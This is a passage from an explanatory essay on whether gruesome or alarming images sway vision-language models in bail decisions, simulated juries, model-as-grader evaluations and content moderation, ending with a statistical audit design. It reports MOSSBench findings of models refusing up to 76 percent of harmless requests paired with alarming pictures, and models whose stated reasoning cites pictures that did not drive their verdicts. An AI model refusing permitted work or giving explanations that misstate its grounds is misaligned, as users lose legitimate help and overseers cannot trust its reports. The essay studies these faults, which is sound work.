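The study's error rates imply that the courts granted bail in about 63 percent of these cases. A program that granted every request would therefore have beaten all four models in their original form.

The models mostly erred by denying bail, and their denials carried little information. Qwen2.5-VL was almost as likely (0.97 times) to deny bail to someone the court had released as to someone the court had kept in custody. Because this likelihood ratio is so close to 1, learning that the model had denied bail should hardly have changed a judge's mind.

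When asked how confident they were, the models answered "high" for about 68 percent of their wrongful denials. Basu and colleagues call this severely alarming. The percentage is hard to interpret without the same figure for correct decisions, because a model might report high confidence about nearly everything.

The results did not differ significantly between Black and White men and women, but the photographs may still have had an effect. A mugshot suggests that a person has a criminal record, so it could have pushed the models toward denial regardless of who was pictured. Individual faces could also have changed verdicts in both directions without changing the average for any group.

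Basu and colleagues do not compare these verdicts with verdicts on the same cases without a photograph, so we cannot tell whether the photographs changed them. Their random pairing would have suited that comparison well, because a stranger's mugshot has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and any change it caused would have been improper. The poor results may have come mostly from the text. It was machine-translated, and the researchers had deleted sentences containing words such as "oppose" and "rejected" to keep out the lawyers' arguments.

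Basu and colleagues masked the image tokens during fine-tuning, so the model had to learn from the case facts alone and could not learn to connect particular faces with particular outcomes. But the model saw the photographs again during testing, and masking does not necessarily remove associations it had already learned elsewhere. The researchers also did not fine-tune a version without the mask, so their results don't show how much the masking contributed. For Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuning alone left accuracy at 41 percent, and adding past cases raised it to 66 percent.

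### Attractive faces and "criminal" faces

Human mock jurors more often convict defendants whose faces look untrustworthy. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested whether VLMs also infer character from appearance. The study used photographs of 462 people, each with and without a digital filter that made the person more attractive. Seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters chose between two labels for each face, such as "confident" and "insecure". The 91 pairs of labels covered jobs, character traits and life circumstances.

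On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers for 84 percent of the pairs. Among the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 93 percent, and in nearly all of these the model chose the good trait more often for the filtered face. (The study's abstract gives slightly higher percentages.)

These percentages are the share of questions on which the filter had a statistically significant effect, regardless of its size. A rise in "trustworthy" answers from 70 to 75 percent would count the same as a rise from 20 to 90 percent, if both were significant. With hundreds of faces and twelve answers for each image, fairly small changes can be statistically significant.

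The models also saw only a face and had to pick one of the labels. A case file would give them better information about the defendant, which might reduce the face's influence. The study is good evidence that these models associate beauty with virtue, but it does not show that an attractive defendant would get a better verdict.

Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, studied the same kind of stereotype in image generation. They asked two image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to edit AI-generated faces to look like people with or without a criminal record. One prompt told the generators not to turn the picture into a mugshot or add text. Another asked for a character in a thriller who would turn out to be innocent or to have a record. Both generators complied with more than 97 percent of these requests.

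The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones. If the generators did not depict criminals in a consistently different way, it would have been right about half the time. It was right 71 to 77 percent of the time for Google's generator and 86 to 87 percent for OpenAI's. Its accuracy stayed close to chance when it had to separate two batches of "criminal" pictures.

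So the generators have a visual stereotype of a criminal, though the classifier may have relied partly on lighting, clothing or expression, not only on facial features. The experiment measured what the models draw, and a model that draws a stereotype on request won't necessarily use it in a verdict. A more direct test would attach each face in a pair to the same case and compare the verdicts.

Some evidence suggests that the stereotypes may carry over. In the main part of the study, Datta and colleagues asked for versions of each face that looked gay or straight. They later asked models to describe the people in those pictures as characters in a novel, without mentioning the earlier request, and the models more often gave the "gay" faces jobs in fashion and theater. Yet the same models almost always refused when asked outright which of two people was more likely to be gay. Developers therefore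 cannot assume that a model ignores a trait in a photograph because it refuses to name that trait.

### Emotional statements to simulated jurors

The closest thing to a mock-jury experiment on recent models uses only text. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented US criminal cases that leave room for doubt, such as a fatal stabbing that may have been self-defense. Each of 20 language models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and judged each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. A lawyer rated every possible verdict for severity, from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the most serious crime.

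The statement left between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average after it. The average change ranged from 0.55 points more lenient, for Gemini 3 Flash, to 0.59 points harsher, for Qwen3. Some of the individual changes may be random, since a model does not always give the same answer twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, became more lenient in 7.4 percent of cases and harsher in 7.0 percent, which is roughly what random variation would produce.

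Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to research in which most human jurors stuck to their first impressions. The resemblance is probably superficial. A human juror who hears the defendant late in a trial has already begun to form a view. The models judged the two versions of each case separately, so they had no earlier impression to stick to.

A harsher verdict after a statement may also be justified. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted the defendant without the statement and convicted him with it, but the statement had given the prosecution evidence, which the juror cited as "his own admission". To separate the effect of emotion from the effect of new information, an experimenter would have to compare each emotional statement with an unemotional one that made the same claims and concessions.

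Wu found that more emotive statements went with more lenient verdicts for a modest majority of the models and with harsher ones for some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics had a stronger and more consistent influence. But the prompts had told the models what kind of juror to play, and GPT-5 mini was following its assigned profile when it wrote "As a mother I feel deep compassion". The result may therefore reflect how models imagine partisan jurors more than how they would judge a case without a role.

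None of these experiments gave a simulated juror a gruesome photograph. The bail study used photographs but had no text-only comparison, and JuryBench's controlled comparisons did not include photographs. An experimenter could add either an autopsy photograph or a neutral description of the same wounds to a JuryBench case, then compare the simulated jurors' judgments.

### When a model grades another model's answer

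VLMs also grade other models' answers. The grader receives a picture, a question about it and an answer, and returns a score. Developers use these scores to compare models and to train them. The picture is usually essential evidence, so a grader can go wrong by neglecting it as well as by letting an irrelevant picture affect the score.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models for both kinds of error. Each model scored answers from 1 to 10, before and after a change to what it received. In one test, the question needed no picture and the researchers added a random, unrelated one. The score should have stayed the same, so they measured:

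stability = 1 − (change in the score / largest possible change)

In two other tests, the question did need a picture. The researchers replaced it with an unrelated picture or a black rectangle. The answer no longer had any visible support, so the score should have fallen, and they measured:

penalty = drop in the score / largest possible drop

A good grader would have high figures in every column of this table:

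| Model | Stability with an irrelevant picture added | Penalty when the picture is the wrong one | Penalty when the picture is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
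| Average of all models | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

For an answer that originally scored 8, the average stability corresponds to a change of about two-thirds of a point. The average penalties correspond to a drop to 4.4 with the wrong picture and only to 6 with a black one. When the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one, the average penalty was 0.98, which would lower the score almost to 1. Most of these graders were much better at noticing that an answer didn't fit the question than that it didn't fit the picture.

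GPT-4.1 mini was excellent at resisting irrelevant pictures (first column), but the other two columns suggest that it probably did so by largely ignoring all pictures. It barely lowered its scores when the picture it needed was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning, by contrast, was very good at catching a wrong picture, but a random picture changed its scores more than those of most other models. This effect was smaller when it reasoned before answering. Prometheus-Vision-13B, a model trained specifically for grading, did badly on all three tests.

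Part of the instability is random, because many of the models also scored the same input differently on repeated runs. But it can't all be random, because LLaVA-Critic-7B had no measurable variation between runs, yet its stability with an irrelevant picture was 0.93. The measure also ignores direction, so it can't show whether an unrelated picture tends to raise or lower scores. The added pictures were chosen at random and not for their emotional content, so the results don't show how a disturbing one would affect the score.

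Because a grader might reasonably object to scoring an answer it cannot check, Lee and colleagues gave three models the option to decline. They declined to score 7 to 26 percent of the samples. In the samples they still scored, they penalized missing information even less than before, so the lack of an option to decline does not explain the problem.

### Graders that trust the text over the picture

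Removing the picture often makes little difference to how well a grader agrees with people. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked six models which of two answers to a question about a picture was better. Without the picture, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters on one benchmark fell from 66.5 to 65.5 percent. Across all six models and two benchmarks, the largest loss was about 4 percentage points, and two models did slightly better on one benchmark without it.

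The graders seem to have favored whichever answer was more detailed. One example involves a question about the name of a park. The correct answer was that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other answer gave an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The grader preferred the invented name, even though, when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined.

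On the first benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 59 percentage points more often when the better answer was the more informative one than when it was the less informative. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 45 points after Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long.

Much of this weakness doesn't show in the benchmark's scores, because the human raters preferred the more informative answer in 68 percent of its pairs. A rule that always chose that answer would have agreed with them slightly more often than any of the six models did. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the rule would be right only half the time, the models' agreement with people fell to around 55 percent. All six are older models, but the result is also a reason to be cautious about the benchmarks, since a grader can score fairly well on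 a test of visual judgment without looking at the pictures.

A vision-language model can perceive an image correctly and still fail to use that information when it judges an answer. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) made incorrect versions of correct answers by changing one visual detail, such as an object's color, and leaving the reasoning intact. Two 7-billion-parameter graders failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5 and 23.5 percent of comparisons. In more than half of these failures, the grader had answered the visual question correctly when asked directly.

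Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, isolated the effect of persuasive text more cleanly, and on newer models. They kept the picture, the question and the answer the same, and changed only whether an explanation accompanied the answer. Averaged over 14 graders, the results were:

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
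|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the graders more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they distinguished between them. This resembles the lowered standard of proof that Lempert described. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points because the extra right answers the graders accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

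Generic explanations that gave no specific support for the answer made the graders slightly stricter, and explanations written for a different question made them much stricter. Of the wrong answers that a grader had called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 36 to 39 percent when they came with a plausible explanation and 10 percent when the explanation was generic. Making a plausible explanation deliberately persuasive had no effect on average.

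Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. They rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them, although GPT-5.6 Luna rejected fewer on a separate set of questions. Cai and colleagues found the largest effects in the open models, whose rejections of wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points.

A model that decides legal cases could have the same weakness, which would hurt any party relying on a photograph to contradict a well-written account. In *State v. Gray*, such a model might have overlooked the bleeding that the autopsy photographs showed and the diagrams did not. It would still pass a test that only checked whether gruesome photographs changed its verdicts.

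## Content moderation, where the image is itself under judgment

A judge can keep a gruesome photograph from the jury and continue the trial, but a content moderator usually can't set the photograph aside, because it may be what breaks the platform's rules. Even then, gore that is central to one rule can be irrelevant to another.

### One post under three rules

Suppose someone in a war zone posts a photograph of a man lying dead in a street, with bone showing through a wound in his leg. The caption is "Soldiers shot my neighbor this morning. Please share."

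Under its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, Meta puts a still photograph of exposed bone behind a warning screen that only adults can open. It removes a video of the same wound, unless the setting is medical. If the photograph showed the body from too far away to reveal any injury, Meta would probably show it only to adults, without a warning screen.

The same policy has a separate rule against sadistic remarks, meaning comments that express pleasure in suffering. If the caption were "Best thing I've seen all week," Meta would remove the post. The rule applies to most imagery that would otherwise get a warning screen. A visibly violent death already meets that condition, so the exposed bone doesn't affect the result.

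Suppose a post shows a photograph of a man who has been shot dead, with the caption "Please share." A rule against incitement covers threats and calls for violence, and this caption is neither. If the caption were "Tonight we do the same to his brothers," the photograph would be relevant, because it shows what "the same" means. But a neutral description, such as "a man who has been shot dead," would convey that equally well. If a model finds incitement when it gets "Please share" with the photograph, but not when it gets "Please share" with the description, the photograph has caused a prejudicial shift in its verdict.

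A model might mistake a gory post for incitement if gore and incitement often appeared together in the posts it learned from. Even if the correlation is real, gore adds little evidence of incitement once the model has read a caption that threatens nobody.

Even the rule about gore does not depend on how horrifying a picture is. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a video of burn victims after a gas truck exploded in Mexico City. Meta removed it, then decided it had broken no rule, because the burns showed no redness, blistering, sloughing or weeping fluid. In another of these cases, a dermatology teacher posted a video of skin peeling from a hand, which exposed flesh but no muscle or bone. The Board doesn't say whether software or people made these mistakes, but either could make them by assuming that an alarming picture breaks the rules.

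### The moderation pipeline

Meta's process is unusually well documented because the Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overrule the company on individual posts, publishes detailed decisions. Several systems may handle the same post.

One of Meta's automated systems compares each picture or video with files that Meta's staff have already ruled on, and treats identical copies the same way. Others, called classifiers, score how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Engineers build these on models that perform tasks such as recognizing what a photo shows, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). If a score passes a set threshold, the system can remove the post without human review. Meta ranks other reported posts for its reviewers by predicted severity, number of views and likelihood of a violation. It typically closes reports that stay low in the queue for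 48 hours, according to the Oversight Board's *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* decision.

A VLM can add a more flexible step because it can compare a post with a written policy. Google's ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, takes a picture and a policy, such as one against gratuitous gore, and returns the probability that the picture violates the policy. If a model receives only the picture, its output cannot reflect a caption that condemns what the picture shows, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the wording of the policy.

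Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had recently begun testing moderation tools built on large language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to these tools only where they consistently outperform its existing systems. People will still write the policies and make the most complex decisions. In one example from the announcement, the AI caught a fake shopping site by considering a real logo together with unusually low prices and a suspicious address. The announcement doesn't explain how the systems weigh a disturbing picture against its caption.

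Meta nonetheless lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to machines, according to RTÉ. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company wanted AI to handle more than 90 percent of reviews for some formats by the end of the year.

Meta's published results don't help much in judging whether this is wise. The March announcement gives figures for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but none for graphic violence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. Precision could be much lower for conflict footage without changing these averages much. If such footage accounted for 1 percent of actions and half of those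 were wrong, the overall figure would fall by less than half a percentage point.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes a Guardian report in which Meta employees said the company's AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, since a system can improve on average while getting worse at the posts that most need context.

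### Pictures that documented abuse

Platforms removed important pictures long before they had VLMs. In 2016 Facebook took down the 1972 photograph of Kim Phuc, a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam, after the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted it. It also removed copies posted by the newspaper Aftenposten and by Norway's prime minister. The rule concerned nudity, so the girl's burns and terror were irrelevant. Facebook at first said it was hard to allow a picture of a naked child in one case and not in others, but it reversed its decision after an outcry, citing the photograph's historical importance. Reuters later reported that trainers had used this picture to teach moderators what to remove, so better image recognition would not have prevented its removal.

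The Oversight Board's *Sudan graphic video* decision describes a similar fault in a rule about gore. The day after a military coup in October 2021, a Facebook user posted a video of a person lying beside a car, with a severe head wound and a detached eye. The caption urged people not to trust the military. Meta's software flagged the post, although no user had reported it, and Meta removed it after human review. Three days later, Meta's specialists decided to allow it as newsworthy, but an internal mix-up kept it offline for nearly five more weeks.

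The Board agreed that the removal had followed the rule, which banned all videos of dismemberment outside medical settings. The policy's introduction allowed people to share graphic material to raise awareness of abuses, but the rule had no such exception. Meta could make an exception for newsworthy posts, but it had done so only 17 times in a year under this policy, compared with 90.7 million pieces of content removed in the first nine months of 2021. The Board recommended allowing posts that document abuses, with a warning screen over them.

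Meta bans the most graphic videos to protect the dignity of the people shown, avoid making violence seem normal and limit psychological harm to viewers, according to its *Policy Forum* (2023) presentation. These are serious reasons, and they apply even when a video is true and the person posting it means well. Meta kept removal as the default, though specialists can allow a video with a warning when they have more context.

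Automation played a larger part in the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* case. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza, with a caption condemning the attack. The video showed injured and lifeless people on the ground, including a child with a severe head injury. Meta's systems removed it without human review, then rejected the user's appeal the same way because the classifiers were highly confident that it broke the rules. When Meta's staff later reviewed the video, they couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited.

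After the October 7 attacks on Israel, Meta lowered the confidence its systems needed to remove graphic posts from the region, which the Oversight Board thought might have made the problem worse. The systems also appeared unable to use a caption's condemnation of the violence as a reason to apply a warning screen. The Board ruled that a borderline video of such public interest should stay up behind a warning. It objected to Meta excluding the restored video from recommendations, because adults who might want to see it would be less likely to find it.

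The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision, issued alongside it, concerned a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her on October 7. The user who posted it urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta had placed a copy in a matching bank, and its automated systems removed the post. The decision had little to do with gore, because the rule banned footage of the moment of a designated terrorist attack on visible victims, even in posts that condemned the attack.

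The Board considered this strict rule justified at first, because Hamas could use such videos to threaten people and humiliate the hostages. But families were soon sharing them to call for the hostages' release. Meta began allowing the videos from selected accounts around October 20 and from everyone on November 16, and the Board said Meta should have moved faster. A system that matches copies of a file cannot detect when people's reasons for posting it have changed.

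Similar removals continued in 2026. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* concerns two videos of people injured or killed during a crackdown on protesters. One was from a Tehran hospital. The other was from morgues in Mashhad, and a user posted it to help people find their relatives' bodies. After the Board intervened, Meta acknowledged that both captions raised awareness and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. It restored both videos behind warning screens.

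These decisions can't show how common such errors are, because the Board selects its cases. In the short decisions about Iran and Mexico City, it considered only posts that Meta had already admitted removing by mistake.

### Harmless requests and hateful memes

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested more systematically whether alarming pictures make models too cautious. In *MOSSBench* (2024), they gave 20 VLMs 300 harmless requests with pictures that might make the requests look dangerous. Refusal rates reached 76 percent, and models with stronger safety behavior tended to refuse more. Some of the pictures contained a harmful object but had an overall meaning that opposed or prevented harm, much like a post that condemns an atrocity.

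Those models are now far out of date. Even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses, so an image's alarming content may not be the only explanation. Refusing a request also differs from removing a post, because an assistant has to decide whether its help could cause harm, while a moderator has to decide whether something already posted breaks a particular rule.

A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can make a hateful meme. Kiela and colleagues at Facebook illustrated this in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) with the line "Love the way you smell today," which is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk. They built a set of 10,000 memes. Many of the hateful ones had near-copies with a different picture or caption that made them harmless. The best model they tried classified 64.7 percent correctly, compared with 84.7 percent for people.

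Models have since become much better at reading both pictures and text, but combining the two is still difficult. *MM-SCALE* pairs each picture with several possible actions, which people rated for acceptability. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The words alone sound risky, but the picture shows an overheated person and a concerned adult in a public place. People rated the action as neutral. Of nearly 22,000 actions, people judged 18 percent from the text alone, 47 percent mainly from the picture and 35 percent from both.

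When two actions shared a picture and people clearly preferred one of them, the models ranked them as people did only 53 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models did worse when one judgment depended on the text and the other on the picture, a situation moderators also face when several rules apply to one post. Most of the pictures were AI-generated and the raters were British or American, so the scores are only a rough guide to moderation.

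The models often mentioned the picture in their reasoning, but removing it rarely changed their verdicts. This matters for how platforms explain their decisions, because a fluent explanation that cites a wound would not show that the wound had determined the verdict. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations for users among the hoped-for benefits of the new systems, and the Board asks for research on how they handle images, video and audio.

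### Removing evidence or leaving harm in place

A system that focuses on violent-looking pictures can also miss serious violations. In August 2023 a Facebook user posted a video in which a member of the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group that Meta bans, announced the capture of a foreign fighter. The video broke one rule by passing on the group's message without condemning it and another by showing a prisoner of war's face, and neither violation depended on gore. Three users reported the video, but the system gave it low scores for severity and views, so nobody reviewed it until the Oversight Board took up the case.

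We don't know whether a lack of blood caused the low score. The Board asked Meta to check whether the video classifier had been trained on enough examples of support for banned groups in different languages and conflicts. Ordinary reviewers also had no authority to enforce the rule about prisoners, so sending them the video might have solved only part of the problem. In another Oversight Board case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, Meta left up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees.

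How readily a platform should remove posts depends on the cost of each mistake, just as a juror's standard of proof does in Lempert's model. But moderators can often choose a warning screen, and juries have no equivalent. Here are some invented costs for a graphic video:

| Action | If the video breaks the rule | If it should stay up |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 10 | 0 |
| Add a warning screen | 4 | 1 |
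| Remove it | 0 | 10 |

If the probability of a violation is 50 percent, leaving the video up and removing it both have an expected loss of 5. The warning screen has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. With these numbers, the screen is the best choice whenever the probability is between about 14 and 69 percent. Throughout that range, an automated system that can only remove the video or leave it up, as was apparently true of Meta's in the Al-Shifa case, will choose an option with a higher expected loss than the screen.

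A warning screen works because much of the harm of a graphic video comes from seeing it unprepared. It does little about a call to kill someone, which is just as dangerous after the viewer clicks through. A model that mistakes gore for incitement therefore especially harms people who document abuses, because it moves their posts from a rule that calls for a warning screen to one where removal is the natural response.

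Wrongful removal also does more harm when there are few other records. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, and in Sudan the military had taken over state media and disrupted the internet. Removing a post doesn't necessarily destroy the evidence, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it had a new approach to retaining potential evidence of atrocities. But it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check, and a retained copy doesn't help a family searching for a body.

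Wars increase both legitimate footage and real violations. Meta estimates that violating graphic content rose from about 0.15 to 0.20 percent of what people viewed on Facebook between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the rise to real-world events. Lowering the threshold for removal catches more violations but also removes more testimony. People who post testimony can appeal its removal, but the prisoner in the Sudanese video depended on strangers to report it, and nobody reviewed their reports.

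## Measuring whether an image moved a verdict without informing it

To find out whether a gory image swayed a VLM's decision to remove a post or find against a defendant, an operator has to give the model the same case several times and change only the image. The verdict alone is not enough, because the goriest images may come with the worst violations or the strongest claims.

### The formula

The quantity to measure is the prejudicial shift:

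prejudicial shift = logit P(verdict | case, image) − logit P(verdict | case, complete neutral description)

The first term uses the probability that the model gives a particular verdict, such as "liable", when it receives the case with the image. The second uses the same probability when the description replaces the image. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

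A probability of 50 percent has a logit of 0, 73 percent has a logit of about 1, and 27 percent about −1. When a model chooses between two answers, the logit of one answer's probability equals that answer's score minus the other's.

Percentages can hide how far a model has moved. A rise from 45 to 55 percent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 1 to 11 percent multiplies them by 12, though both are 10 points. In logits, these changes are 0.40 and 2.50. Logits also connect the shift to Lempert's likelihood ratio. A shift of 0.40 means that the picture moved the model as much as new evidence with a ratio of about 1.5 would. If the description already contains everything relevant, the ratio should be 1 and the shift should be 0.

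The main weakness is that the description may omit something relevant, in which case part of the shift is legitimate. Omissions are common in ordinary captions. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) had VLMs describe 657 images, then had a text-only model answer roughly 50 questions per image from the captions alone. It estimates that an application that answers 90 percent of such questions correctly from the images would answer only 74 to 81 percent correctly from the best models' captions.

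A neutral description should do better, because its writer knows which decision it has to support. An operator can check the description by adapting the *CaptionQA* method. People list every question about the picture that could affect the verdict, then one person answers from the picture and another from the description, with "cannot tell" as an option. They revise the description wherever the answers differ. This check will miss any detail that nobody thought to ask about, so a small shift in a case with a complicated photograph is weak evidence of prejudice.

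Some of the shift may also come from the format. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models passages that contradicted the answers they would otherwise have given, either as text or as a picture of the same text. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the passage 2.5 times as often when it was a picture. On another, GPT-4o followed the picture about a quarter less often than the text. Differences like these come from neither new information nor a reaction to blood.

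### Five versions of each case

The formula replaces the description with the image, so a model that reads photographs badly would miss facts as well as see gore. The audit avoids this by keeping the description in every version and adding the image to it. An operator whose real system receives only images should also test it with images alone.

| Added to the case | Compared with | What the difference isolates |
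|---|---|---|
| Neutral description only | (baseline) | |
| Description and a neutral image | Description only | The effect of having any picture |
| Description and the inflammatory image | Description and a neutral image | The effect of the disturbing content |
| Description and a toned-down copy of the image | Description and the inflammatory image | The effect of graphic detail in the same scene |
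| Description and the model's own caption of the image | Description and the inflammatory image | The effect of seeing the picture instead of reading about it |

The neutral image is necessary because almost any picture can disturb a model's answers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) added unrelated app screenshots to science questions that needed no picture, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 85.9 to 69.3 percent. An operator who compared a gruesome photograph only with plain text might mistakenly attribute a similar disruption to the gore.

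The neutral image should resemble the gruesome one in size, format and subject. In the guardrail case, it could be a photograph of the driver's leg in a clean bandage. A blank rectangle would be a poor substitute because it differs from a photograph of a wound in many ways besides gore.

The toned-down copy might blur the wound or remove the color, as long as it keeps every relevant fact. If the model gives the same verdict with this copy as with the neutral image, the graphic detail caused the shift. If it gives the same verdict as with the graphic original, the model may be responding to the scene itself, such as a hospital bed or a body on the ground.

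The caption's effect is harder to interpret. If the caption moves the verdict as much as the picture did, words can produce the effect too, perhaps because the model wrote "horrific" where the neutral description gave a wound's length. If it moves the verdict less, the caption left something out, which could be emotive content or a relevant fact. As in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, the extra writing step may also account for part of the difference.

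One drawback of keeping the description beside the picture is that even accurate text can interfere with how a model reads an image. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), true descriptions of unusual pictures lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Thinking by 8 to 14 percentage points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 21. This problem affects the comparison between the inflammatory and neutral images less, since both come with the same description.

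### Does the image weaken other evidence?

An image can also make a model less responsive to the rest of the case, as color photographs apparently did to some of Salerno's mock jurors. To test for this, the operator writes a weak and a strong version of evidence unrelated to the image, such as the company's safety records. The model judges each version twice, once with the neutral image and once with the inflammatory one.

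Suppose that, with the neutral image, the model finds against the company 60 percent of the time when the company's records are weak and 30 percent when they are strong. With the inflammatory image, the figures are 68 and 50 percent. Replacing weak records with strong ones therefore divides the odds of liability by 3.5 with the neutral image but only by 2.1 with the inflammatory one (a drop of 1.25 logits versus 0.75).

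The comparison uses logits because percentages alone could mislead here, as with Salerno's jurors. The test can also detect when a model has become too harsh on strong defenses and too lenient on weak ones, even if its overall rate stays the same. LLaMA-3.2-90B's answers flattened in roughly this way when moral dilemmas were presented as pictures.

The test needs many cases because its estimate contains the random error of four groups instead of two. With these numbers, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 550 separate cases in each group.

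### A picture that should change the verdict

A model that ignores every image would pass every test so far, because its prejudicial shift would be zero and it would still respond well to other evidence. But it would be useless in a case that depended on a photograph.

The audit therefore needs a positive control, a test in which a working system should show an effect. Suppose the parties disagree about whether the guardrail had a warning sign before the crash, and the written case leaves this open. One version of the case includes an earlier photograph showing the sign, and another includes a photograph of the same spot without the sign. If the sign matters to liability, the two photographs should move the verdict in opposite directions. If each photograph makes the model's verdict harsher, the model is reacting to the presence of a picture.

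Some of these controls should be gruesome. A model might read a road sign correctly but pay little attention to an autopsy photograph.

Without such controls, an operator could pick the worse of two models. Lee and colleagues found that the larger version of LLaVA-Critic was more stable than the smaller one when they added an irrelevant picture (0.97 against 0.93). But the larger version lowered its scores much less when it needed a picture and was given the wrong one (0.25 against 0.45).

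### A worked example

These results are invented. An adverse verdict is one against the defendant.

| Version | Adverse verdicts | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Description and neutral image | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| Description and inflammatory image | 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |

The inflammatory image raised the rate of adverse verdicts by 15 percentage points over the description alone. Adding any picture accounted for 5 of those points, and the disturbing content accounted for the other 10. In logits, the total shift is 0.61, with 0.20 from the presence of a picture and 0.40 from its content (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The disturbing content multiplied the odds of an adverse verdict by about 1.5.

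Whether the operator can trust these numbers depends on how many cases produced them. For two separate groups of cases, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of adverse verdicts. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 45 against 55 percent:

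n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.01 ≈ 390

Detecting the neutral image's 5-point effect would take about 1,530 cases per condition, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this calculation. It can also correct for the number of comparisons. This matters in an audit with five versions of each case, because some differences will look significant by chance.

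The cases have to be independent. Ten rewordings of the guardrail case are not ten independent cases, because a model that finds the company liable in one will probably do so in the others. If answers to rewordings of the same case had a correlation of 0.5, 39 cases with ten wordings each would provide only as much information as about 71 independent cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

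The logits in the table come from average rates, which can understate the shift in individual cases. Suppose half the cases start with a logit of −2 and half with +2, and a picture adds 0.40 to each. The average rate of adverse verdicts rises from 50 to 54 percent, and the logit of that average rises by only 0.17. A statistical model that estimates a separate starting point for each case avoids this problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes such models for AI evaluations in general.

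### Judging the same case twice

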